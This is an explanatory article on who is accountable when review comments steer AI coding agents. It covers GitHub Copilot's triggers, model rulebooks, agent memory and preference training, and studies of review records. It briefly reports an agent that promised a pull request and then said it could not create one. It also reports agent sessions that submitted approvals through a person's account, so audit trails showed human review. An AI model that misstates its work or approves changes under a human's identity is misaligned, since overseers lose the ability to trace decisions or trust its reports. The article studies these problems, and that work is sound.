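# Who is accountable when human review comments steer an AI agent's next output

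## What happens when a person reviews an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with limited human input. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, draft reports and contracts, and run calculations. People usually check an agent's work before anyone relies on it, and they leave review comments on the draft, code or report, such as "This figure looks wrong" or "This clause is one-sided."

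When someone comments on a colleague's draft, it is normally clear who did what. The author decides whether the comment has merit and answers for any changes. An AI agent may also act on a comment, often within minutes, so a remark meant as criticism can work as an order. Steering means changing what an agent does next, whether or not the person meant to give an order.

### One round of review

Software teams reviewed code long before AI agents existed. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal, in-person inspections of the 1970s to today's written reviews, in which people read and comment on a proposed change when they have time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes review as both a quality gate and a way for a project to pass on knowledge and negotiate responsibility.

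GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, offers an agent called Copilot. The process starts in a repository, which is a project's code and the history of its changes. Someone writes an issue, a short note describing a task or a fault, and assigns it to Copilot as they would to a colleague. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a training unit for developers, the agent receives the issue's title, its description and the comments already on it, but not anything people add later. Within seconds it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that stays open for comment until someone merges it, or applies it to the project's main version. Until then the agent's work sits on a separate branch, a parallel copy that leaves the main version unchanged.

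The agent saves its work in commits, individual changes that each carry an identifying code, a time and an author. People can follow along in the session log, a stored record of what the agent read, wrote and ran during one stretch of work, and they can stop the session. When the agent finishes, it asks whoever assigned the task to review its work. That person may also be the operator, the person or organisation that starts an agent and controls its settings and permissions, though in a company an administrator often manages the settings.

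A reviewer can then attach a remark to a single line, or submit a review with one of the three decisions defined on GitHub's *Pull request reviews* page. "Approve" means the change is ready to merge, "Request changes" means the author should address the feedback first, and "Comment" leaves general feedback without doing either. Anyone with permission to read the code can comment, but fewer people can steer Copilot. Since an update announced in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot has acted only on comments that mention it by name and come from someone with the right to change the code. It marks such a comment with a pair of eyes, resumes work and adds new commits to the same pull request. The person whose comment the agent acts on is the commenter. The team can repeat this loop as often as it likes.

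Approval ends the round. The approver is the person whose approval opens the way for others to use, merge or publish the output. Where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who assigned the task does not count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* page states that another reviewer must approve before the merge. Microsoft gives the reason: the merge should follow an independent review. But administrators decide whether a repository requires approvals in the first place, and a click on "Approve" reveals little about how closely anybody read the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cite earlier research in which ordinary code reviews already tended towards brief discussion, few reviewers and rapid approval. (GitHub also puts the word "approve" on a second button, which lets automated workflows such as tests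 run on the agent's code. Pressing that one merges nothing.)

Developers generally still expect to review code now that AI agents can write it. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies in 2024 and 2025, and found that 47 per cent expected to be spending more time on review in five years, while 23 per cent expected to be spending less. Several expected a large increase in machine-written code that someone would have to read.

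### Why most of the evidence comes from software

A pull request shows its description, comments and reviews, successive commits, automated test results and a comparison of the old and new files in one place, according to GitHub's *Pull requests* page. Anyone can read this material on public repositories, and researchers can collect it in bulk. Nothing comparable exists for comments on draft contracts, for example. Duma and colleagues drew on AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests with labels for human and agent authorship. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) uses 483,889 review comments from public repositories in which agents opened pull requests between December 2024 and September 2026.

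Still, these collections cover only part of what happens. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* leaves out private and industrial code, replies in comment threads, and remarks in a pull request's general conversation. These omissions matter more for some agents than for others. Copilot takes most of its requests through comments that mention it, whereas developers often direct Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, from their own computers and may leave no public comment. Outsiders probably cannot see most of the work on software for hospitals and pharmacies.

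Research papers go through the same stages. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes taking Claude Code through a calculation in particle theory and 110 versions of the resulting paper. His rule was to give only written prompts and never edit the files himself. At one point the paper's central formula was wrong, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the error was. He then told the agent, in two sentences, which part was wrong and that it should derive a replacement from first principles. The agent corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it. Schwartz was the operator, commenter and approver, and the paper's acknowledgments include a statement that he is fully responsible for its content. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated system that takes a project from a field of study to a finished paper. It also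 lets a person step in at any stage to improve the draft.

In office documents, different people tend to fill these roles again. Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude (an AI company is one that trains the model or sells the agent), offers a Microsoft Word add-in that works through a document's comment threads, edits the passage each comment refers to and replies with a note on what it changed. One sample request in Anthropic's guide is to address "the partner's comment" on a section about risks. The partner may have written that comment for a human colleague, who then passed it to the add-in. If the colleague has turned on tracked changes, each edit stays pending until someone accepts or rejects it.

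### An invented example: the dose warning

Suppose Ana works on a program for pharmacies. She assigns an AI agent to write a warning that appears when the dose of a certain drug is too high, and the agent's draft shows the warning for any dose above 100 mg. Ben reviews the draft and comments, "This warning fires too often." The agent raises the threshold to 150 mg. Carla approves the new version, and it goes into the program. Later a prescription for 130 mg, a harmful dose, passes without a warning.

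Carla approves, and not Ana, because Ana assigned the task and her own approval would not count under a rule like GitHub's.

Ben's complaint may well have been valid, since pharmacists who see a warning on every other prescription could stop reading it. But his comment contains no number and, taken literally, no request. The agent could have addressed the complaint in other ways, such as showing the warning once per prescription instead of on every screen, or taking the patient's weight into account. It could also have asked Ben which warnings he thought were needless. Unlike Schwartz, who told his agent both what was wrong and what to do about it, Ben only named a problem. The agent chose the remedy, and Carla let it through.

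A programmer who later wanted to know where the figure of 150 came from could use the "blame" feature in Git, the software that keeps the history of the code. According to GitHub, blame displays the author, time and revision of the last change to each line. Despite its name, it does not establish whether anyone did wrong. For the threshold, it would lead to the commit in which the agent changed the number. Ben's comment and Carla's approval are on the pull request, not in that commit.

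### Five meanings of "responsible"

People may give different answers about who was responsible for the missed warning without disagreeing, because they are answering different questions. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) applies a version of his scheme to AI systems under the headings of causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), which concerns engineers and innovation, also distinguishes accountability from blameworthiness. Five senses of responsibility are enough to analyze the dose case.

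The plainest sense of responsibility is having caused something. If Ben had kept silent, the warning would presumably have gone in at 100 mg and caught the dose. The outcome might also have been different if the agent had picked another remedy or Carla had sent the change back. Ana's task made no such difference, because without it the program would have had no such warning and the 130 mg prescription would still have passed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, so it is a sensible place to begin. But it isn't enough to establish either, since nearly everything that happens has many causes, most of them innocent.

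A second sense is having a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes retrospective responsibility, when people judge someone for what she has done, from prospective responsibility, which includes the duties that come with a role. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, even if nothing ever does. For example, GitHub lets a project name "code owners" and automatically asks them to review changes to their part of the code. If Carla were the code owner for dose limits, she might have a duty to check the number against a medical source. If her employer had asked her only to check that the code runs, her duty might be much smaller. The example doesn't include enough detail to tell which duty she had.

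Someone who is accountable for an output must explain it, answer challenges to it and see that errors are corrected. Much of this definition comes from political science. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever has the standing to demand an account, such as a superior, a court or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition also applies to a pharmacy that wants to know why its software gave no warning. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, so a company could publish every comment and session log from the dose case and still have nobody who is obliged to explain them. The duty to correct errors is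 an addition to Bovens's definition, included because a pharmacy will want the threshold fixed as well as explained.

Reviewers already look for a person who will answer for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they did not reject pull requests merely because an AI had written them. Whether they were willing to spend time on one depended partly on whether a person answered questions about it and whether someone identifiable would own the code after the merge. Dorner and colleagues argue that once AI writes the code, points out its defects and proposes the fixes, developers remain formally accountable, but it becomes less clear who actually evaluates the code.

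Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong, and it requires more than having caused the harm. Theories of blame differ on whether the further requirement is carelessness, knowledge of the danger or control over the result. A person can be accountable without being blamed, because they may owe an explanation and give a good one. Bovens notes that forums often judge the people who come before them favourably and even reward them.

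Liability means that the law can make someone pay or punish them. It can exist without blame, as when the law makes a seller pay for a defect that no one at the firm could have found. People can also be to blame without being liable, since plenty of blameworthy conduct breaks no law.

Credit, the counterpart of blame, is the judgment that someone deserves recognition for a good result. Suppose the 130 mg prescription never arrives. Pharmacists see fewer needless warnings, start paying attention to the ones that remain, and catch a 200 mg dose they would otherwise have approved. Ben's comment, the agent's edit and Carla's approval are unchanged, but credit need not be divided the same way as blame. Ben could deserve credit for noticing the needless warnings even if 150 mg was a bad choice.

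## When does a review comment become an instruction?

Ben's complaint led to a threshold of 150 mg that he never asked for. For that to happen, software had to pass his comment to the agent, and the agent's language model had to infer a task from a comment that didn't state one. The companies that sell agents write explicit rules for the first step and have changed them several times since 2025. The second step depends mostly on how an AI company trained its model.

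### From the comment to the new version

When Ben posts his comment, it is only a message to whoever reads the pull request. GitHub's software then checks whether the comment should start the agent, for example by looking at who wrote it and whether it mentions the agent by name. If the comment fails this check, called the trigger, the agent does not start.

If the comment passes, the software assembles the model's input, which can include the task, the project's rules, some of the code and the comment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for model behavior, describes such input as a list of messages. Each message has a role that marks its source: OpenAI, the developer who built the application, the user, the model's own earlier output, or a tool (a program the model can call). The user role is also a "catch-all" for data the developer wants the model to have, so a user message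 may contain text the user never wrote.

The model then infers what someone wants and generates either a reply or a call to a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. The new version appears on the pull request as one or more commits.

A comment can become part of an agent's input without triggering anything. When somebody assigns Copilot an issue, it receives the comments already there, whoever they were written for. Suppose a pharmacist had written "Maybe 150 would be more sensible?" on Ana's issue weeks before Ana thought of using an agent. The pharmacist was only thinking aloud to colleagues, but the agent would still read the comment together with the task, and it could well be the reason for the number.

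### How Copilot's trigger changed

According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, as of July 2025 Copilot considered each comment on its pull request and decided whether to start a new session in response. It responded only to people with write access, who can change the project's code, and it could ignore a comment that did not seem intended for it. A developer could mention @copilot to be sure of a response, or remove Copilot from the pull request to prevent one. Copilot would not respond later to comments she added while it was removed. If she simply wrote down a doubt, she could not be certain whether Copilot had taken it as an instruction until an eyes emoji appeared next to her comment.

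In August 2025, in response to feedback from users, GitHub began requiring them to mention Copilot to start the agent. GitHub said people could now leave notes and thoughts "without Copilot interpreting them as commands". Ben's complaint might have started the agent under the July rule, but under the August rule the agent would not have acted until he or a colleague mentioned Copilot.

With the @copilot mention, a person now decides whether a comment is addressed to the agent, but the model still has to decide whether the comment makes a request. For example, "@copilot This warning fires too often" is addressed to the agent but doesn't include a request.

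In *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request*, from September 2025, GitHub announced that the agent would keep context from one session to the next instead of exploring the repository and reading the same files again. GitHub said this would make the agent faster and more reliable. Presumably, a comment from the first round can now also influence the third, even if a different person starts that round.

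In March 2026 GitHub let people call on Copilot to change existing pull requests directly, where it had previously opened a new pull request on top of the old one. One of the sample requests in GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* is "@copilot Address this comment". With those words, one person can turn another person's criticism into an instruction. Ben might write his complaint to Ana, expecting her to argue with him about it, and Ana might reply with that line. She gives the order, but his complaint supplies its content. Both are then commenters, since the agent acts on both remarks. Ben would not need write access for this, and he might not know that anyone on the project uses an agent. (At launch the feature did not cover pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project in which outsiders usually prepare their contributions.)

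A review comment can trigger an instruction that someone wrote earlier. The creator of a Copilot automation writes a prompt once and chooses what triggers it. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* announced in August 2026 that the trigger could be a new comment on an issue or pull request, and that the creator specifies which comment text counts. GitHub suggests using this to update documentation or investigate error logs. According to a June 2026 version of GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, an automation is visible only to its creator, not even to the repository's administrators. Other people can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt, but only after it has run. If that still holds for comment triggers, a reviewer could type the chosen text in an ordinary remark and start a task that she has never read.

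GitHub attributes the resulting code to the automation's creator, who cannot approve it. By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make an AI system do something its user did not ask for. Teams can turn this protection off. Cursor, a rival coding tool, also filters out comments from bots so that one program's comment cannot set off another, according to a reply on its support forum in *Automations*. The June version of GitHub's page limits automations to private and internal repositories, so researchers who collect public pull requests would not find them.

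### Whose words should the model follow?

Once the agent is running, the AI company's own rules apply, and OpenAI's form a chain of command. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, root rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Below these is a "No Authority" category for tool outputs, text quoted in a message and other untrusted text. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

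Whether Ben's comment counts as an instruction therefore depends on how the agent's developer passes it along. If the software puts his words into a user message as plain text, they have a user's authority. If the agent fetches the comment with a tool or receives it as a quotation, his words have no authority until Ana's instruction, "Address this comment," gives them hers. Ben can't tell from his screen which method the developer used.

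The order of comments can also matter, because under the 2025 text a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. Suppose Ben asks for fewer warnings, and an hour later another reviewer asks for more. If both comments arrive as user messages, the model should follow the second reviewer, even if Ben is the one who knows about drugs. The chain of command ranks sources by their role in the conversation, not by their expertise.

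Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions its model, Claude, should weigh. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists them as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and the end users. Other text can also reach the model, for example in a search result or a shared document. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to treat instructions in such text as information, not directives. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding what to do based on what its principals want.

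These rules make it harder for a stranger to take over an agent, but they don't prevent a stranger's complaint from steering it. Suppose Ana has asked her agent to get the pull request ready for approval, and Ben's complaint is blocking that approval. Even if the agent gives Ben's words no authority, it has good reason to act on them because doing so helps it do what Ana asked. A commenter who only informs an agent may therefore have nearly the same effect as one who instructs it.

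Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The rulebook that applies can also change within a single pull request, because Copilot offers models from several companies and GitHub lets people pick one when they post a general comment.

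### Reading a wish into a complaint

AI companies do not want their models to take a complaint like Ben's literally and change nothing. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" as their actions become more consequential. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend.

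OpenAI's new *Model Spec*, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model then replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model should consider how the person might respond to information they have overlooked, and tell them about it. It should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz adds that the model should seek clarification where needed or offer safer alternatives. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed.

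By these standards, the agent should probably have asked Ben which warnings he meant, or at least pointed out that a higher threshold would let some doses through without a warning. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, but also says that agents should fill in missing details on their own while controlling the side effects. An agent that stopped to ask about every detail would be of little use. The rules leave room for judgment about when a missing detail is important enough to ask about. A dose limit seems clearly important enough, though the agent would have to recognise that.

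The 2025 *Model Spec* distinguished two kinds of error. A model might misunderstand the task, as when someone asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. Or it might understand the task but carry it out badly, and one of OpenAI's examples is giving an incorrect medication dosage. The 150 mg figure could be either. If Ben only meant that the warning appeared on too many screens, the agent misunderstood him. If he did want a higher threshold, the agent picked a dangerous one. A clearer comment might have prevented the first error, but not necessarily the second. According to Mowshowitz, the new version classes both as failures that originate with the model.

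*CodeReviewQA* (2025) is a three-part test of how well language models understand review comments. The model has to recognise what type of change the reviewer wants, find where in the code to make it and identify the right solution. In the dose case, Ben's comment gives some help with finding the place but hardly any with identifying the solution. *CodeReviewQA* points out that revising code in response to a comment requires understanding the reviewer's unstated expectations as well as the technical details.

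Even a direct order can leave a lot unstated. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* includes a case in which an agent had changed one file and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file the pull request had not touched. About 6.5 per cent of the comments on agents' pull requests in that study named existing code outside the change. An agent that receives such a comment has to search the project for that code. The reviewer can easily check whether the new version uses the function, but it is much harder to check whether a warning now fires the right number of times.

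Evidence on how often agents act on human comments is indirect. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people reviewed human-written code, their conversations led to related code changes more often than conversations involving AI agents did. Conversations about AI-written code also contained the most comments on average. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, apparently the same study, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

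These results could mean that agents ignore or misread comments, and the study suggests that agents may have trouble keeping track of context over several exchanges. But there are less worrying explanations. Under a rule like Copilot's, a comment that doesn't mention the agent is not supposed to change anything, and Duma and colleagues found that about two thirds of human comments on agents' pull requests didn't steer an agent or another bot. A reviewer may also fix the code herself. The comparison also covers conversations in which the AI agent was the reviewer, where a lower rate of changes might only mean that people ignored its advice.

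None of these figures measures how often agents misread comments. To measure that, researchers would need to find out what each reviewer meant, probably by asking soon after the comment. A code change after a comment does not show that the agent understood it. In the dose case, a study of this kind would have counted Ben's comment as a success because a related change followed.

### How long a comment lasts

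A review comment affects at least one session, in which the agent reads it, changes the code and stops. Since September 2025, Copilot has kept context that allows a comment to influence its work for as long as the pull request is open. After that, the comment's direct effect is limited to whatever it changed in the code.

A comment can last longer if it becomes a rule for the project. A person can write the rule into an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Copilot can also store a rule on its own. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes "memories" that an agent saves when it finds something likely to matter for future tasks. Each consists of a subject, a fact, a reason and references to the lines of code that support the fact. When an agent starts a new session, the system adds the project's most recent memories to the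 agent's input. Only the actions of people with write access can lead to a memory, and each memory applies only within the same repository.

GitHub's main example is a version number that must match in three files. Copilot noticed this requirement while reviewing an experienced developer's pull request. After the dose case, Copilot might store that overdose warnings start at 150 mg, with a reference to the line that sets the threshold. Months later, someone who has never heard of Ben could ask for a similar warning on another screen and get 150 mg again. The example in GitHub's article has no field for the name of the person whose work or comment led to the memory.

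The agent checks the lines of code that a memory refers to before using it. GitHub tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and pointed to irrelevant or non-existent lines, and the agents consistently found and corrected the contradictions. The check protects well against outdated or invented facts, but it would not help in the dose case, because the code had already been changed to 150 after Ben's complaint and so would match the memory.

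In GitHub's experiment, developers merged 90 per cent of Copilot's pull requests when it had memories and 83 per cent when it did not. So memories made the agent's work more acceptable to the people who asked for it. They may also have improved the code, but a merge rate can't establish that.

Memories expire after 28 days, but the system encourages agents to save useful ones again, which restarts the 28 days (GitHub, 2026). Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers to two paid plans since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). By May, Copilot was also storing personal preferences, which GitHub describes as stated or implied, and keeping them for each user across projects. If Ben showed a general dislike of frequent warnings, Copilot might apply that preference to his other projects. Facts about a repository stay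 with the repository, even after Ben leaves. All contributors can see them, and the repository's owners can delete them (GitHub, 2026).

A comment's influence lasts longest if the comment becomes training data, whether or not its writer knew or agreed. GitHub asks people to rate Copilot's pull requests with a thumbs up or down and states that it uses this feedback to improve the product and Copilot's solutions. That could include training, but the wording doesn't make this clear. However, the general method AI companies use to train models on people's choices is well known.

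It starts with two outputs for the same request, A and B, and a person who chooses between them. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each output a score so that the scores predict such choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the outputs' scores. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability. This is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A is ahead by one point, and 88 per cent if A is ahead by two.

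A company could turn a review comment into a choice between two outputs by showing the reviewer two possible responses to it. Suppose output A raises the threshold, and output B leaves it alone and asks Ben which warnings he finds needless. Both have a score of 0, so the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Ben is busy and chooses A. Training then adjusts the scores to make his choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the formula gave that choice a lower probability. Here the shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a step size of 1, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The scores now differ by one point, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 73 per cent.

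The company then trains the agent's model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In a simple version, the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 1 and the model used to produce A and B equally often, A's weight is now e^0.5, about 1.65, and B's is e^(−0.5), about 0.61. A's share is 1.65/(1.65 + 0.61), so the model raises the threshold 73 per cent of the time instead of 50.

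This matters to strangers because a reward model scores outputs from their text, so an adjustment for one pair also affects similar outputs. An engineer at another company who complains about a noisy alarm might now be more likely to get a higher threshold and less likely to get a question. The example exaggerates the effect of one choice, since companies train on so many comparisons that Ben's would make almost no difference. But if thousands of busy reviewers prefer a quick fix to a question, their choices add up. The formula uses only which output each person preferred, so a choice Ben made to save time counts as much as one he made after checking a medical reference. The owners of a repository can find and delete a Copilot memory, but they have no similar way to find and remove one reviewer's choice from a trained model.

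## Do the records show who steered and who decided?

Ben's comment, the agent's next commit and Carla's approval would all be on the pull request, and on a public project anyone could read them. Duma and colleagues used records like these to measure how much human review of agents' work is steering. They examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review. Agents were the only reviewers of another 23 per cent, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16 per cent. People wrote 11,118 comments, 28 per cent of which were commands to an agent.

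The difference from ordinary review is clearest in projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In these projects, people visibly took part in almost the same share of each, about 30 and 31 per cent. But commands to an agent made up 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written pull requests and under 2 per cent on human-written ones.

Someone may have reviewed a pull request that has "no recorded review". If Ben had not commented and Carla had approved the change without writing anything, the study would have counted the pull request as unreviewed, however carefully she had read it.

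### Commands, suggestions and complaints

Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with a rule-based classifier, a program that searches for fixed patterns of words. It first looks for comments that combine the name of an agent, such as Copilot or Claude, with a command such as "fix", "run" or "update", and counts these as steering. It then looks for commands to other automated tools, such as those that run tests. It counts everything else as human review, including both detailed objections and simple thanks. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the program had classified 96.5 per cent of them correctly.

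That accuracy applies to the wording of comments, not their effects. "This warning fires too often" doesn't name an agent or contain a command, so the program would count it as human review even if the agent raised the threshold in response. Under the rule Copilot followed in July 2025, the agent could have done this without being mentioned. The human review category also includes instructions to revert particular files, which an agent could easily treat as commands.

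The method also overcounts, because the list of agents includes CodeRabbit, which reviews code, and "review" is one of the commands. Someone who asks CodeRabbit for another review is commanding an agent but isn't directly changing the next version of the code. The 28 per cent is best read as a measure of explicit commands. The share of comments that changed an agent's next output could be higher or lower.

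Reviewers also appear to explain less and ask less when an agent wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that 33 per cent of human comments on agent-written code made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, compared with 12 per cent on human-written code. Only 17 per cent of comments on agent-written code sought to understand the change, compared with 31 per cent on human-written code. However, only 6,519 of the study's conversations, about 2 per cent, involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and a language model classified the comments.

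One of the study's examples suggests that some of the extra rounds of discussion it found on agent-written code may reflect failed steering rather than closer scrutiny. A reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests. The conversation ran to 16 turns, and many of them may have happened only because the agent had not done what the reviewer asked.

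Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agent-written code into twelve themes. The largest theme, at 38.5 per cent, was whether the code did the right thing and how to build its features. Simplifying the code accounted for 14 per cent, documentation for 11 per cent, style and requests to undo something for about 10 per cent each, and security for 3 per cent. The model's theme matched a human annotator's for 79 per cent of a sample of 571 comments.

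People may not have raised most of these concerns. Haider and Zimmermann describe no step that separates people's comments from those of AI reviewers, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the comments in Duma and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same dataset. The themes also don't distinguish between orders, questions and complaints. "This warning fires too often" and "Raise the threshold to 150" would probably both count as comments about what the code should do.

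The amount of steering visible to researchers depends heavily on the tool. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 364 merged pull requests that researchers read by hand. In 56 of them (15 per cent), a person had sent the agent feedback that it acted on or had added commits of their own. All but two of the 56 came from Copilot or Devin, another coding agent. The 56 included only one of the 167 Codex pull requests and none from Claude Code, probably because developers mostly steer those two from their own computers.

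Copilot offers the most evidence to study because anyone can read its session logs on public projects. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, collected the logs of 7,581 pull requests that began when someone assigned Copilot an issue. In 42 per cent, at least one person later gave it more work by mentioning it in a comment, typically in two rounds. In the 20 pull requests the researchers read closely, people mostly proposed a different way to build something, refined what they wanted, pointed out bugs or corrected a misunderstanding of the task. Teams merged 78 per cent of the pull requests with follow-up comments to Copilot and 62 per cent of those without. The comments may have improved the code, but people may also have been unwilling to spend time on work they were going to reject.

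### An approval that nobody can trace to a decision

All of these studies rely on accounts to tell people from agents. Duma and colleagues, for instance, looked for disguised bots partly by searching for bot-like usernames. An agent that worked through a developer's own account would pass as that developer.

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found that this had been happening at his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it controls software changes and protects clients' data. An auditor can pick any change and ask who approved it. The company's rule required each change to the main version to have approval from an account other than the author's and to pass an automated test.

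Manji was also running many Claude Code sessions at once. The sessions wrote code, reviewed his colleagues' changes and merged pull requests, mostly through his GitHub account. He studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them to agents by labels on the work or by the account that opened them.

From 3 October the company applied its rule without exceptions. Excluding routine bot updates, teams merged 263 pull requests into the main version after that date, and every one had the required approval. But in 71 cases, or 27 per cent, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those, the change also carried an agent's label. Agents had both built the change and submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

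Over a slightly longer period, starting on 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests. Agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals.

As Manji intended, a session reviewed a colleague's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Sometimes it was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the session. He didn't record which, and GitHub's entry looks the same either way. Nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 merges, so Manji warns against reading them as 71 missing human decisions.

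Manji combined two sources to find out what the agents had done. GitHub supplied the account, the time and the exact version of the code for each approval. The session logs on his computer, about 2,240 files, contained the commands the agents had issued. He searched the logs for every approval or merge command and matched each one to the event that followed on GitHub, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and up to four hours for a script that waited for tests. He checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand, and 29 of the 30 matches were right. In the other case, an agent had performed the merge, but with a later command.

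A match shows that an agent issued the command, but not who wanted it issued. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a GitHub rule that stops people from approving pull requests they asked Copilot to create. This rule has a similar limitation, because it compares accounts and cannot identify who is using them.

The other 192 merges were approved from the two engineers' accounts, but agents took part in these reviews too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings against real data and decided what to post. Manji had no session logs from the engineers' computers, so he could not compare this description with what their agents had done.

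The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. In the invented dose case, by contrast, a remark that wasn't an order changed the code.

Manji's study covers one company, where the rule applied without exceptions for only two weeks. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to write about and managed both of the engineers he surveyed. He also used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. Client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the session logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. But the central finding is unflattering to him, so he had little reason to exaggerate it. One case is enough to establish that an ordinary-looking approval can come from an agent, but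 not to estimate how common this is elsewhere.

Records can also understate human involvement. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) identified 54 merged pull requests in which an agent appeared to be the approver. In 61 per cent of them, a person had reviewed the code before a bot merged it.

### What better logs would add

Claude Code deletes its session logs after about 30 days. Manji could reconstruct his agents' actions only because he began before all the logs were gone, and he had none from before 14 September. Copilot's records last longer. In March 2026, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced that every Copilot commit would contain a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it. The commit names Copilot as its author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

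This would help a good deal in the dose case. A programmer who wondered about the 150 figure could use "blame" to find the commit, follow the link and see whether the agent had read Ben's complaint before changing the number.

But reading a comment and then making a change doesn't prove that the comment was the reason. Sohail and colleagues had to infer the connection from timing because their dataset didn't link comments to sessions. They assigned each comment that mentioned Copilot to the next session, and if several came before the same session, they treated them as one intervention. Suppose Ben complains about the warning, another reviewer asks for simpler code, and the agent then makes five edits. The timing doesn't show which comment led to which edit. The method also leaves out comments that don't mention Copilot. If Ana replied to Ben's complaint with "@copilot Address this comment",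 only her reply would count as an intervention.

The agent's own account of its reasons could fill some of these gaps. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, listed eleven things reviewers want to know about a change and asked which of them reviewers could learn from a session log. Only one was directly available, which was the agent and model that did the work and the task it had. Reviewers can learn the reasons for a change only in part, because the log contains what the agent wrote about them. Estes and colleagues would label such statements as the agent's explanation and separate them from observed facts, such as which files it opened or whether a test passed. They propose giving reviewers a short summary in which every item cites a step in the log, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

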